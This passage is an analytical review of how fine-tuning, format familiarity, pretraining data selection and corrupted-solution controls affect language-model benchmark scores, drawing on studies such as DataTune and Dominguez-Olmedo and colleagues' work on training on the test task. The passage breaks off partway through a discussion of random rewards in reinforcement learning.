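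A language model writes fully synthetic data to match the target task, so these data partly test whether practice with the format explains DataTune's gains. Over the five tasks other than the Russian one, they raised scores by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 6.1 for DataTune. The cause and effect score stayed at 37.2, and the Python score fell slightly. If practice with the format were enough, the synthetic data should have helped about as much as DataTune's examples. Format alone is therefore a poor explanation of DataTune's gains on those five tasks, provided that the synthetic examples copied the format equally well.

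Nearly three-quarters of the apparent gain from putting existing data into the right format comes from the Russian task. Rows that kept their original format lowered the average to 25.2, 11 points below DataTune. Without the Russian task, the gap shrinks to 3.6 points, and the rows in their original format do better than few-shot prompting, at 30.2 against 27.8.

The remaining gap has several possible causes besides format. The reranking may have given DataTune a better source for its rows. DataTune also discarded unsuitable rows, and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote some of its answers and wrong options. The experiment changed all of these at once.

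Rewriting seems to have mattered least on cause and effect, the task with the largest gain. Existing data alone raised the score from 37.2 to 52.9, which is four-fifths of DataTune's gain. The remaining difference is three items out of 153, or a single question if there were only 51. Gandhi and colleagues don't name the source dataset for this task. It may already have consisted of two-option questions about causes and effects, which would have given the model practice at the question type without any reformatting. Adding fully synthetic examples to DataTune's lowered the score to 41.2, so more examples in the target format hurt here, or at least didn't help.

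Familiarity with the format, or something close to it, is a much better explanation for the gains on the Russian task. The same base model scored 0.0 after training on existing data, 54.0 after training on fully synthetic data and 86.0 after training on both. A score of 86.0 means 93% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about medical texts in Russian. A few thousand examples are unlikely to have taught Mistral-7B that much Russian or medicine, so it probably already had most of the necessary knowledge. A model would score 0.0 by giving the same answer to every question, if "yes" and "no" were equally common. If the model was doing this, training could raise the score a lot just by changing how readily it chooses each answer. This would also explain how DataTune's examples, which were in English by mistake, raised the score by 8.2 points.

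### Learning from the larger model's answers

Distillation, in which a small model acquires some of a larger model's abilities by training on its outputs, is a serious alternative explanation for the gains, because GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote many of the answers in DataTune's examples and scored more than twice as high as Mistral-7B on average. If so, the small model would have gained real abilities, but the rewritten datasets would account for less of the improvement.

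If distillation drove the gains, one would expect them to be larger on tasks that GPT-3.5-Turbo does well, since its answers there are more often right. DataTune's gains follow that order closely:

| Task | GPT-3.5-Turbo's own score | Gain from DataTune | Gain from fully synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 96.7 | +19.7 | 0.0 |
| Russian medical | 90.6 | +8.2 | +14.2 |
| Python descriptions | 75.6 | +8.9 | −1.5 |
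| Implicatures | 64.2 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Temporal sequences | 50.6 | +0.4 | +4.5 |
| Elementary math | 30.4 | −1.6 | +0.9 |

Only the Russian and Python tasks are slightly out of order. Six gains in random order would match the larger model's ranking this well less than 1% of the time. But this pattern was found by looking through a finished table, and several of the gains are within sampling error. It also has other possible explanations. For example, a task that is easy for GPT-3.5-Turbo may be easier for any model to learn.

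The last column is stronger evidence against the distillation account. A language model also wrote the answers in the fully synthetic data, but the gains from those data do not show that pattern. On cause and effect, where the larger model was almost perfect, the fully synthetic data produced no gain. The existing data produced most of DataTune's gain on that task without any answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

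Distillation fits the Python task best. Training on the existing data, which had no descriptions to learn from, left the model's score unchanged. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote every description in DataTune's version. With the combined dataset, Mistral-7B scored 84.5, above GPT-3.5-Turbo's 75.6. A small model that only copied its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would not be expected to outperform it. But the lead is again four items out of 60, so it is weak evidence against distillation.

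### Possible overlap with the test

Gandhi and colleagues compared their training examples with the BIG-Bench items for variety and difficulty, but they report no check for test items, or close equivalents of them, among the training examples. The source datasets and BIG-Bench were all public, so some examples could be semantic duplicates of test items. The smaller the test, the fewer leaked items it would take to produce a given gain. Four would be enough to produce DataTune's whole gain on the Python task. The cause-and-effect task would take 15, or five if the test had 51 questions. The existing data did well on the cause-and-effect task, and a public collection of such questions is where one would expect to find duplicates, so the possibility is worth taking seriously.

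Leakage is less of a worry for elementary math. The training data probably came from math_qa, for which Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MathQA* lists 29,837 training rows, far more than DataTune needed. We don't know whether any of them match BIG-Bench's math items. But even if each of the 3,000 training examples had matched a different test item, they would have covered less than 8% of the test. The score also fell after training, so any overlap did not visibly help the model.

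Even if a check found no duplicates, the gain on the cause-and-effect task could come from familiarity with two-option questions about causes or from a better grasp of causes in general. Telling these explanations apart would require a control benchmark, which the experiment did not include.

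## Gains from familiarity with a type of question

Mistral-7B may have improved on cause-and-effect questions only from practice at choosing between two options. One model's result on one small test can't show how much such practice helps, but a comparison of many models can. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models and found that practice with the task could explain nearly all the lead newer models had over older ones on two widely used benchmarks.

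Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" for any choice of training data that draws on knowledge of what a benchmark tests, even if the data contain no test items. The term covers reformatted data and pretraining mixtures that developers chose because they gave the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Their remedy is to give every model the same training on the test task before comparing them, an idea that later testing methods develop further.

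### Newer and older models with equal compute

The models range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided them at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then. Qwen 1.5's developers, for example, mixed instructions and responses into the pretraining data. StableLM 2's developers reformulated some pretraining datasets to look more like question answering, which is close to what DataTune does.

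A fair comparison must allow for compute, the number of calculations that went into pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated it as 6 × parameters × tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and fitted this formula to the scores on each benchmark:

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is compute and *r* is the accuracy expected from guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log *C* reaches *c*ₑ, and *α* is the rate at which accuracy rises after that. *N* is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. *ε* is random noise.

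On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, *θ* was 0.073, a lead of 7.3 percentage points. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, the lead was 19.1 points.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 worked math problems. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about 0.5 points on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the change came from the older models, many of which had scored no better than guessing before the fine-tuning and then gained more than ten points. The newer models gained less, as one would expect if they had already been trained on similar questions.

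Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran a test with only the older models, fine-tuning a copy of each of the larger ones on the same data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. Further fine-tuning of both groups cut each lead to 0.6 points. This shows that practice can produce a lead of the observed size, but not that the newer models got theirs this way.

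Practice also changes how models rank. In a longer preprint version from 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that giving models the same fine-tuning moved them by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, where one model moved 21 places.

### The same questions with and without options

The most direct evidence about question type comes from an experiment that changed the test but not the models. It relies on two ways of scoring questions with a fixed set of possible answers. One such question is "Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?", with the possible answers oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium.

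| | Cloze scoring | Multiple-choice scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads | The question alone | The question, then "A. oxygen", "B. carbon dioxide", "C. nitrogen", "D. helium" |
| The scoring program compares | The probabilities of the four answers as continuations of the text | The probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D |
| The model is right if | "carbon dioxide" has the highest probability, usually after a correction for length | "B" has the highest probability |

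A model can pass the cloze version and fail the multiple-choice version if it can't connect "carbon dioxide" with the letter B, or if it favours A whatever the question. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) presents evidence of the first problem in Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind. The 7-billion-parameter version appeared to have some of the knowledge that MMLU tests but not the ability to pick the matching letter. Of three versions, only the one with 70 billion parameters did better than guessing on an artificial test that required no knowledge, only finding the letter next to a given token.

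Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested all the models on two benchmarks that normally use cloze scoring, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The researchers used the usual scoring first, then tested the models again with the items rewritten in the style of MMLU. They also tested MMLU with cloze scoring. The table gives the difference between newer and older models with equal compute, in percentage points.

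| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The 6.8 for MMLU comes from the comparison with cloze scoring; the main analysis gives 7.3. Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant. The same models answered the same questions, and the newer ones had a clear lead only when the prompt listed the options. If they had known more science, they should also have led under cloze scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, not necessarily because they know more.

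The fine-tuning data for all three benchmarks were the same 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets, though these included ARC's own training questions, so content may explain part of the ARC result. HellaSwag is a clearer test because its everyday scenes have little in common with exam questions apart from the lettered options. The lead there still fell from 11.4 points to 0.9, so content seems to have played little part in closing that gap.

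The familiarity may even be specific to the number of options. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, equal fine-tuning reduced the lead of newer models from 3.6 points to only 2.4. Most of the fine-tuning questions had four options, so the models had hardly practised choosing letters after D. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and it was no longer significant.

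Solved examples in the prompt did not give older models the same benefit. Each MMLU question came with five solved examples, each HellaSwag question with 10 and each ARC question with 25. Mistral-7B had only two in the BIG-Bench experiment, so they don't rule out a gain from familiarity with the question type. Mistral-7B was not one of the 56 models, but it came out in September 2023, so it belongs with the older ones, which had the most to gain from practice.

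Gains from familiarity with a type of question are separate from gains in answer format. Format matters more when a program has to find the answer in the model's text. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied four models' gains on multiple-choice tests after reinforcement learning, and found that where the models put their answers accounted for 82% of the gains reported by common scoring programs.

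#### Is cloze scoring a fair measure of knowledge?

The conclusion about MMLU depends on cloze scoring being able to detect a difference in knowledge, and there is reason to doubt that it can. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with both lettered options and cloze scoring. Average accuracy on MMLU was 63.6% with options and 40.1% with cloze, while on HellaSwag it was 34.4% with options and 70.8% with cloze. Many exam questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make little sense without their options, whereas HellaSwag's answers continue a scene, which is natural text for a language model to predict. Cloze scoring could therefore hide some of what a model knows about MMLU's subjects.

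Unsuitable scoring is unlikely to have hidden the whole lead, however. Cloze scores in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study rose steadily with compute, so they do reflect differences between models. The pattern is also the same on ARC and HellaSwag, even though Lee and colleagues' models did much better on ARC with options and much better on HellaSwag without them. If unsuitable scoring were hiding the lead, the lead should have appeared on HellaSwag, where cloze scoring suits the questions.

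#### Does practice help with other question types?

Training on multiple-choice questions seems to help mainly with multiple-choice questions. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 11,842 benchmark items as a multiple-choice, a true-or-false, a fill-in-the-blank and an open question. Training on the multiple-choice versions alone mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy and had little effect on the share of items that a model could solve in all four forms. Training GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on all four forms raised that share from 12.1% to 19.6%.

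Practice also matters less for models with more pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models scored at chance on MMLU if they were trained with less than about 10²² calculations, roughly the compute used for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After training on 64,000 practice questions, that threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, the compute used for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Such brief training is unlikely to have added much knowledge of 57 subjects to models this small. They probably already contained some of that knowledge, but their scores didn't reflect it before the practice.

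*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes using generated data to teach multiple-choice questions to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers had a larger model, Gemma3 12B, write four questions about each of a set of web documents. They also compared other small models on MMLU before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and good responses). Those with relatively little pretraining improved considerably, but those pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens improved little or not at all. The strongest models of late 2026 therefore probably have little to gain from practice at ordinary multiple choice, though they could still be unfamiliar with an unusual question type.

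### Why the GSM8K result is harder to interpret

On MMLU, the lead disappears when every model gets the same fine-tuning. It also disappears without fine-tuning when the answer options are removed. GSM8K questions are already open-ended, so there is no equivalent of the second test, and the conclusion for GSM8K depends entirely on the fine-tuning results.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used a different kind of fine-tuning data. They combined MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, two collections of math problems with worked solutions, largely written by language models. MetaMathQA includes variations on GSM8K's own training questions. A model that learns from 600,000 solved problems may become familiar with how word problems and their solutions are usually written, but it may also get better at mathematics. The older models caught up after fine-tuning, which shows that such data can supply whatever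 the newer models had. If the newer models had learned more mathematics from similar problems during pretraining, their 19-point lead was a real difference in skill, and fine-tuning gave the older models the same skill.

The term "training on the test task" covers both possibilities. That is reasonable for comparing models fairly, but neither the term nor the results on MATH Level 5, a set of harder competition problems, can settle what a gain consists of. The same fine-tuning reduced the lead on those problems only from 1.6 to 1.3 points, and the lead remained significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the data lacked the mathematical notation common in those problems, but newer models may also have had some mathematical ability that the data didn't teach.

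The adjustment assumes that additional practice eventually stops helping and that the researchers supplied enough to reach that point. Otherwise, the models that had more practice before fine-tuning would still have an advantage after equal fine-tuning. As evidence, the researchers cite older models catching up, but this is somewhat circular because interpreting that result requires the same assumption.

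Fine-tuning could also have closed the gap by making newer models worse. At the usual learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, it lowered the accuracy of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers used a lower rate for these. As a further check, they gave every newer model the best of five learning rates, while the older models kept their original ones. This turned the older models' half-point lead on MMLU into a half-point lead for the newer models, so harm from fine-tuning can't explain much of the MMLU result. They did not repeat the check on GSM8K.

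A separate statistical analysis gives an idea of the remaining uncertainty. It divides newer models' advantage into a part due to training on the test task and a part due to everything else.

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| From training on the test task | 7.1 points (standard error 1.8) | 16.8 points (standard error 3.2) |
| From anything else | −0.4 points (standard error 0.9) | 0.0 points (standard error 3.2) |

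For GSM8K, the standard error is 3.2, so an advantage of about six points from other sources cannot be ruled out. For MMLU, the corresponding margin is less than two points.

### Pretraining text that resembles a benchmark

Developers can also match a model to a benchmark as early as pretraining, by choosing which web pages to train it on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method for this called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). BETR doesn't change the text of the pages, so any gain must come from the selection.

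The method first converts benchmark training questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The researchers then rank the documents by similarity to each question, and a document's score depends on its best rank for any question. A document about photosynthesis can score highly because it is close to one biology question, even if unlike all the others. The researchers train a small classifier to recognise high-scoring documents and use it to pick the best tenth of the whole collection, measured in tokens.

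The study measured the effect by training more than 500 models. With documents chosen to match ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, a model needed 36% to 56% of the compute that the best existing selection methods required to reach the same average score. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to benchmark questions. Choosing the documents with test questions instead of training questions made almost no difference (62.4 against 62.3), so leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation for the gain.

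The gains did not extend to all other benchmarks. The researchers assembled 39 more and tested 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, on both these and the first group. DCLM-Baseline, one of the existing methods, selects documents that resemble a set of instructions and popular explanations from Reddit.

| How the documents were chosen | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
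|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the ten popular benchmarks raised their average score by 1.7 points over DCLM-Baseline but lowered the average on the others by 2.1 points. Targeting the 39 did not lower scores on the ten, so the breadth of the target seems to matter.

Selecting documents for one benchmark at a time shows more clearly what the models learned. These models also had 7 billion parameters but were trained on only 140 billion tokens.

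| Benchmark used to choose documents | ARC Challenge | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 51.4 | 48.4 | 58.1 | 25.3 |
| MMLU | 47.2 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 25.3 |
| HellaSwag | 40.3 | 28.7 | 61.5 | 15.6 |
| TriviaQA | 43.7 | 42.2 | 50.4 | 48.8 |

Each benchmark has its highest score in the row where it guided the selection. But content also carried over between tests of factual knowledge. Documents chosen for TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions without answer options, led to an MMLU score of 42.2, compared with 28.7 for documents chosen for HellaSwag. Practice at picking letters is unlikely to explain this, unless the TriviaQA selection happened to include many multiple-choice quizzes.

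An earlier experiment also suggests that content matters. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling* (2024) matched pretraining text to individual tasks and scored each answer by its probability given the question, much like cloze scoring. Matched text still helped, although this scoring used no lettered options. Fine-tuning a general model on the task's own small training set, between 200,000 and 2 million tokens, helped less. Pretraining on matched text therefore seems to give a model something that fine-tuning on a small set of practice questions doesn't.

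Familiarity could still explain part of BETR's advantage. In their preprint, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that "higher quality" pretraining data, such as DCLM-Baseline, may owe much of its reputation to containing more material that resembles the test task. Their method would test this for BETR by fine-tuning all the models on the same practice questions and measuring how much of the difference remains. The BETR researchers did not check whether their gains persist after further training.

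The case for narrow selection also weakens as models grow. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ calculations, but based on the researchers' fitted curves, keeping about 30% would work best at 10²³.

### Repeated and simplified text as stand-ins for benchmark data

BETR's results show a trade-off in scores. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a related effect inside the model. They define a benchmark shadow as a gain on targeted tests without a proportional gain in broader ability, and propose that training data concentrated on benchmark-like patterns can cause lasting changes in a model's parameters.

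The researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch under four conditions, using about 1.2 trillion tokens each time. The conditions differed in the first half of the data or in the learning rate, and the second half of the data was always the same diverse mixture. For each weight matrix (a table of the model's parameters), they then calculated a number called α, which describes how the strength of the patterns in the matrix is distributed. Values between 2 and 6 usually indicate good training.

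| Condition | First half of the data | Matrices with α between 2 and 6 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Diverse text | 78.6% |
| Different learning rate | Diverse text | 61.2% |
| Repetition | A random tenth of the text, ten times over | 81.3% |
| Simplified rewriting | The text rewritten in more common words and forms | 77.2% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the model recovered from repetition but not fully from simplified rewriting. On this measure, the evidence for lasting damage is very weak. The percentages are consistent with a total of 224 matrices, seven in each of the model's 32 layers, so the rewriting condition differs from the baseline by three matrices, compared with a difference of 39 from the change in learning rate. The irregular values they found in the deeper layers after simplified rewriting are better evidence for their view, but they report only one training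 run per condition, so some of the irregularity could be ordinary variation between runs.

Neither data condition used benchmark-style examples. Repeating a random tenth of the text makes the data less varied without making them more like any test. In the rewriting condition, a larger model simplified ordinary prose and converted programs to JavaScript, but its instructions were to leave exercises, the text most likely to resemble benchmark questions, unchanged. Zou and colleagues describe both conditions as simplified models of what benchmark-focused selection does to data, and the results apply to real reformatted data only if that comparison holds.

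They also report no benchmark scores for the four conditions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either kind of data raised a targeted score or lowered a broader one. The scores they do report are for other models. AndesVL-4B slightly outperformed Qwen3-VL-4B at answering questions about documents (96.0 against 95.3) but did far worse on MathVision, a test of mathematics with images (27.1 against 51.6). That uneven profile is consistent with a benchmark shadow. But the two models were trained differently in many ways, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't identify the cause.

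In a further experiment, they removed repeated instructions from the training data of a model that handles both images and text. Average scores rose in four of five groups of benchmarks, but the share of matrices with α in the favourable range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%. Because this measure can get worse while most scores improve, it is a poor substitute for the missing scores.

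## Training on the right form with the wrong content

Cloze scoring changes the test and leaves the models alone. Researchers can also leave the test alone and damage the training data. They take a set of solved examples, keep the solution style, spoil the mathematics, and fine-tune another copy of the model on the result. If this copy improves as much as one trained on the intact examples, correct content was not what the model needed. The share of the gain that survives is

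share kept = (score after damaged examples − score before training) / (score after intact examples − score before training)

This control is informative only if corrupting the solutions removes the correct content and preserves the form, and both are hard to do. A solution with a wrong final answer can still consist mostly of correct steps, while shuffling the steps disrupts the style as well as the reasoning.

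### Ten examples with damaged solutions

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, applied this control to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For each of five mathematics benchmarks, they picked ten similar problems from a public collection. The model's instruct version, which its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, wrote the solutions. They then trained the model in 20 passes through the ten examples. They say the model learns "format", by which they mean the solution style of step-by-step working, not the box around the final answer.

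The illustrations in the table are invented and use the problem of the baker who bakes 4 trays of 6 rolls and sells 9.

| Ten training examples | What a solution could look like | Average score | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.8 | |
| Correct solutions | 4 × 6 = 24. Then 24 − 9 = 15. Answer: 15 | 64.0 | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 4 × 6 = 24. Then 24 − 9 = 14. Answer: 14 | 62.6 | 94% |
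| Shuffled steps | Then 24 − 9 = 15. 4 × 6 = 24. Answer: 15 | 52.4 | 56% |
| Garbled characters | 4 × 6 = 2#4. Th%n 24 ~ 9 = 15. Answer: 15 | 51.6 | 53% |
| Mismatched solutions | 4 × 6 = 24. Then 24 − 9 = 15. Answer: 180 | 46.7 | 34% |
| Answers only | Answer: 15 | 8.3 | None: the score fell |

The 94% is approximate. Yang and colleagues repeated the training on correct solutions with five different sets of ten examples, and the average score on GSM8K was 89.9, well above the 84.2 used in the table. If we use the repeated runs for the four benchmarks that have them, training on wrong answers keeps 89% of the gain. The starting score is also uncertain, because they report the untrained model's score on a college mathematics benchmark as 21.6 in one table and 37.5 in another. With the higher figure, training on wrong answers still keeps 94% of the gain, but training on mismatched solutions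 keeps only 25%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from learning to imitate the form of a solution. Their results show that the final answers in the examples hardly needed to be right, but not that content is unimportant, since every heavier kind of damage removed close to half of the gain or more. Shuffling and garbling damage the style as well as the content, so we can't tell which of the two lowered the score. Mismatched solutions keep the style intact, and they had the lowest average score of the four, although Yang and colleagues write that shuffling and garbling hurt more. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 54.2 before training and 48.4 after training on mismatched solutions.

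Training on answers without the solutions tests the effect of the answer format alone, because the examples still show the final answer in its box. The score on GSM8K fell from 59.4 to 2.6, so learning the answer format cannot explain the gain from full solutions. Correct answers could still be useful as training material, because a model of this kind does its calculation in the text it writes, and these examples trained it to skip that text.

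The amount of data also mattered little. Yang and colleagues trained one model on eight examples, two for each of four benchmarks, and its average score on those benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 62.4. With ten examples per benchmark the average was 65.3, and with 2,500 it was 64.2. Eight solved problems can't teach a model competition mathematics, so most of this gain must have come from abilities the base model already had.

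### Models that ten examples barely change

Results in the appendix to the same study are evidence against applying this conclusion to language models in general. Yang and colleagues trained other base models on the ten correct solutions and compared each with its instruct version. They averaged the scores over the earlier five benchmarks and a further set of olympiad problems.

| Base model | Before | After ten examples | Instruct version | Share of the distance covered |
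|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.1 | 46.9 | 57.2 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 | 22% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 59.2 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 0% |

After training on ten examples, only the smaller Qwen models closed most of the gap with their instruct versions. If the instruct versions were better only because they had learned a solution style, and ten examples were enough to teach it, every model should have done so. A natural explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B acquired most of its mathematical skill in pretraining and ten examples were enough to bring it out, while Llama and DeepSeek-Math had less skill to bring out. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the weaker models failed to learn the style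 from so few examples.

For DeepSeek-Math-7B, their suggestion fits the detailed scores better. On four of the six benchmarks, its scores before and after training match to the first decimal, so the training probably hardly changed what the model wrote. If it didn't learn the style, we can't use its scores to measure how much the style helps. The zero for the 72-billion-parameter model has a similar problem, because Yang and colleagues trained models above 7 billion parameters by adjusting only a small number of added parameters.

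Llama's modest gain may be no larger than a better prompt would give. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.4 on MATH-500 before training and 16.4 afterwards. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested the same base model, which scored 13% when given only the question and 19% when the prompt included four solved examples.

Correct step-by-step solutions can also lower a score if they come from the wrong teacher model. When DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model that writes long chains of reasoning, supplied the ten solutions, the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 34.5 to 31.2. Solutions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama instruct model lowered the average to 30.4, while those from the 8-billion-parameter version raised it to 44.1. All these solutions had correct answers and showed their steps, so "step by step" covers several styles, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B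 could use some much better than others.

The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports a related effect, in which fine-tuning a model on another model's outputs often makes it substantially less capable. The post tentatively attributes this to an unfamiliar reasoning style that the model is bad at using. A small amount of training on unrelated data, enough to restore the model's own style, recovered most of the lost performance, so the skill had evidently survived the fine-tuning.

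Some evidence from inside the network also suggests that fine-tuning mostly draws on existing abilities. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* compared features, meaning recurring patterns of internal activity, before and after fine-tuning, and found that the training repurposed the base model's features and created no new ones for reasoning. Blocking the features that both versions shared made the reasoning disappear. Strengthening the relevant features in base models, without any fine-tuning, improved performance by 3.46%, a small effect next to the gains of 20 points or more in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

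### Flawed solutions by a model and correct ones by people

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a model wrote both the correct and the wrong solutions. Chandra and colleagues added a comparison with solutions written by people. They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned smaller base models on human solutions, model solutions with correct answers, or model solutions with wrong ones. The scores below are percentages. MBPP tests Python programming, and in Countdown the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target.

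| Test | Model trained | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answers | Model solutions, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | none exist | 21 | 38 |

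Solutions with wrong answers beat human solutions in every row that has both. On MATH-500 the margin is only two points, or ten questions, and Chandra and colleagues report each model's best score at any time during training, which inflates all the results. Human solutions were also a weak baseline there, since training on them took Gemma-2-2B to 17%, the score it already reached with four solved examples in the prompt. The margins on GSM8K are too large to dismiss for these reasons. Wrong answers slightly beat correct ones on GSM8K, probably because of how the problems were chosen. Wrong solutions exist only for problems that the larger model sometimes fails, which should be harder than average, whereas the correct solutions came from a random selection.

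Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that model-written text is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the smaller model would write itself. Their evidence is the initial training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text before training on it. For Gemma-2-2B on the MATH problems, this loss was 0.86 for human solutions, 0.57 for model solutions with correct answers and 0.58 for those with wrong answers.

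To test this explanation, they had the large Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B from 17% to 20% on MATH-500, and Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%, its best result with any of the data. The mathematics was supposed to stay the same, so these gains are evidence that style matters. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable than the originals. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, fell from 3.996 to 3.873. That difference seems too small to explain a seven-point gain, so the paraphrases may also have been clearer or more explicit.

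The other explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer contains many correct steps. Chandra and colleagues read small samples of solutions by the Gemma model. They found only minor problems in six of ten solutions with wrong answers, and fundamental flaws in four of ten with correct answers. In one problem, a student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. There are nine possible programmes, of which three include both mathematics courses, three include only algebra and three include only geometry. The model reached nine by counting the three programmes with both courses three times, so an automatic check would mark this solution correct.

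Their last experiment distinguishes between the two explanations, and it shows that content matters a great deal. They had the large Gemma model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them into the correct ones in increasing proportions.

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Gemma-2-2B on MATH-500 | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
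| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

The initial loss hardly changes from row to row, so all five datasets were about equally close to the model's own writing. The score still fell from 23% to 8%, below the 12% that the model gets without any training or examples, so familiar style with false content produced no gain. This also suggests a different explanation for Yang and colleagues' 94%. Their examples with wrong answers may have worked so well because most of the reasoning in them was sound.

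Correct answers matter more for some tasks than for others. On Countdown, all three models scored roughly twice as high after training on correct solutions as after training on wrong ones. A Countdown answer is an exact sequence of operations, and a partly correct sequence teaches a model less than a partly correct proof does. The untrained models also scored 0% without examples, so training had less existing ability to bring out.

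### Rewards from a coin toss

Reinforcement learning allows a more radical version of this control. In the usual method for mathematics, the model writes a group of solutions to each training problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An algorithm called GRPO then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

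Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of solution *i*. If four of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets *A* = 1 and each wrong one gets *A* = −1. Training makes solutions with positive *A* more probable and those with negative *A* less probable.

The control is to replace the checking program with a coin toss. The model still practises on the same problems with the same algorithm, but the rewards contain no information about which solutions are right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a formula that makes this precise. Suppose a wrong solution gets a reward with probability *ρ*⁺ and a correct one misses its reward with probability *ρ*⁻. Then the useful part of the reward shrinks by the factor

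*J* = 1 − *ρ*⁺ − *ρ*⁻

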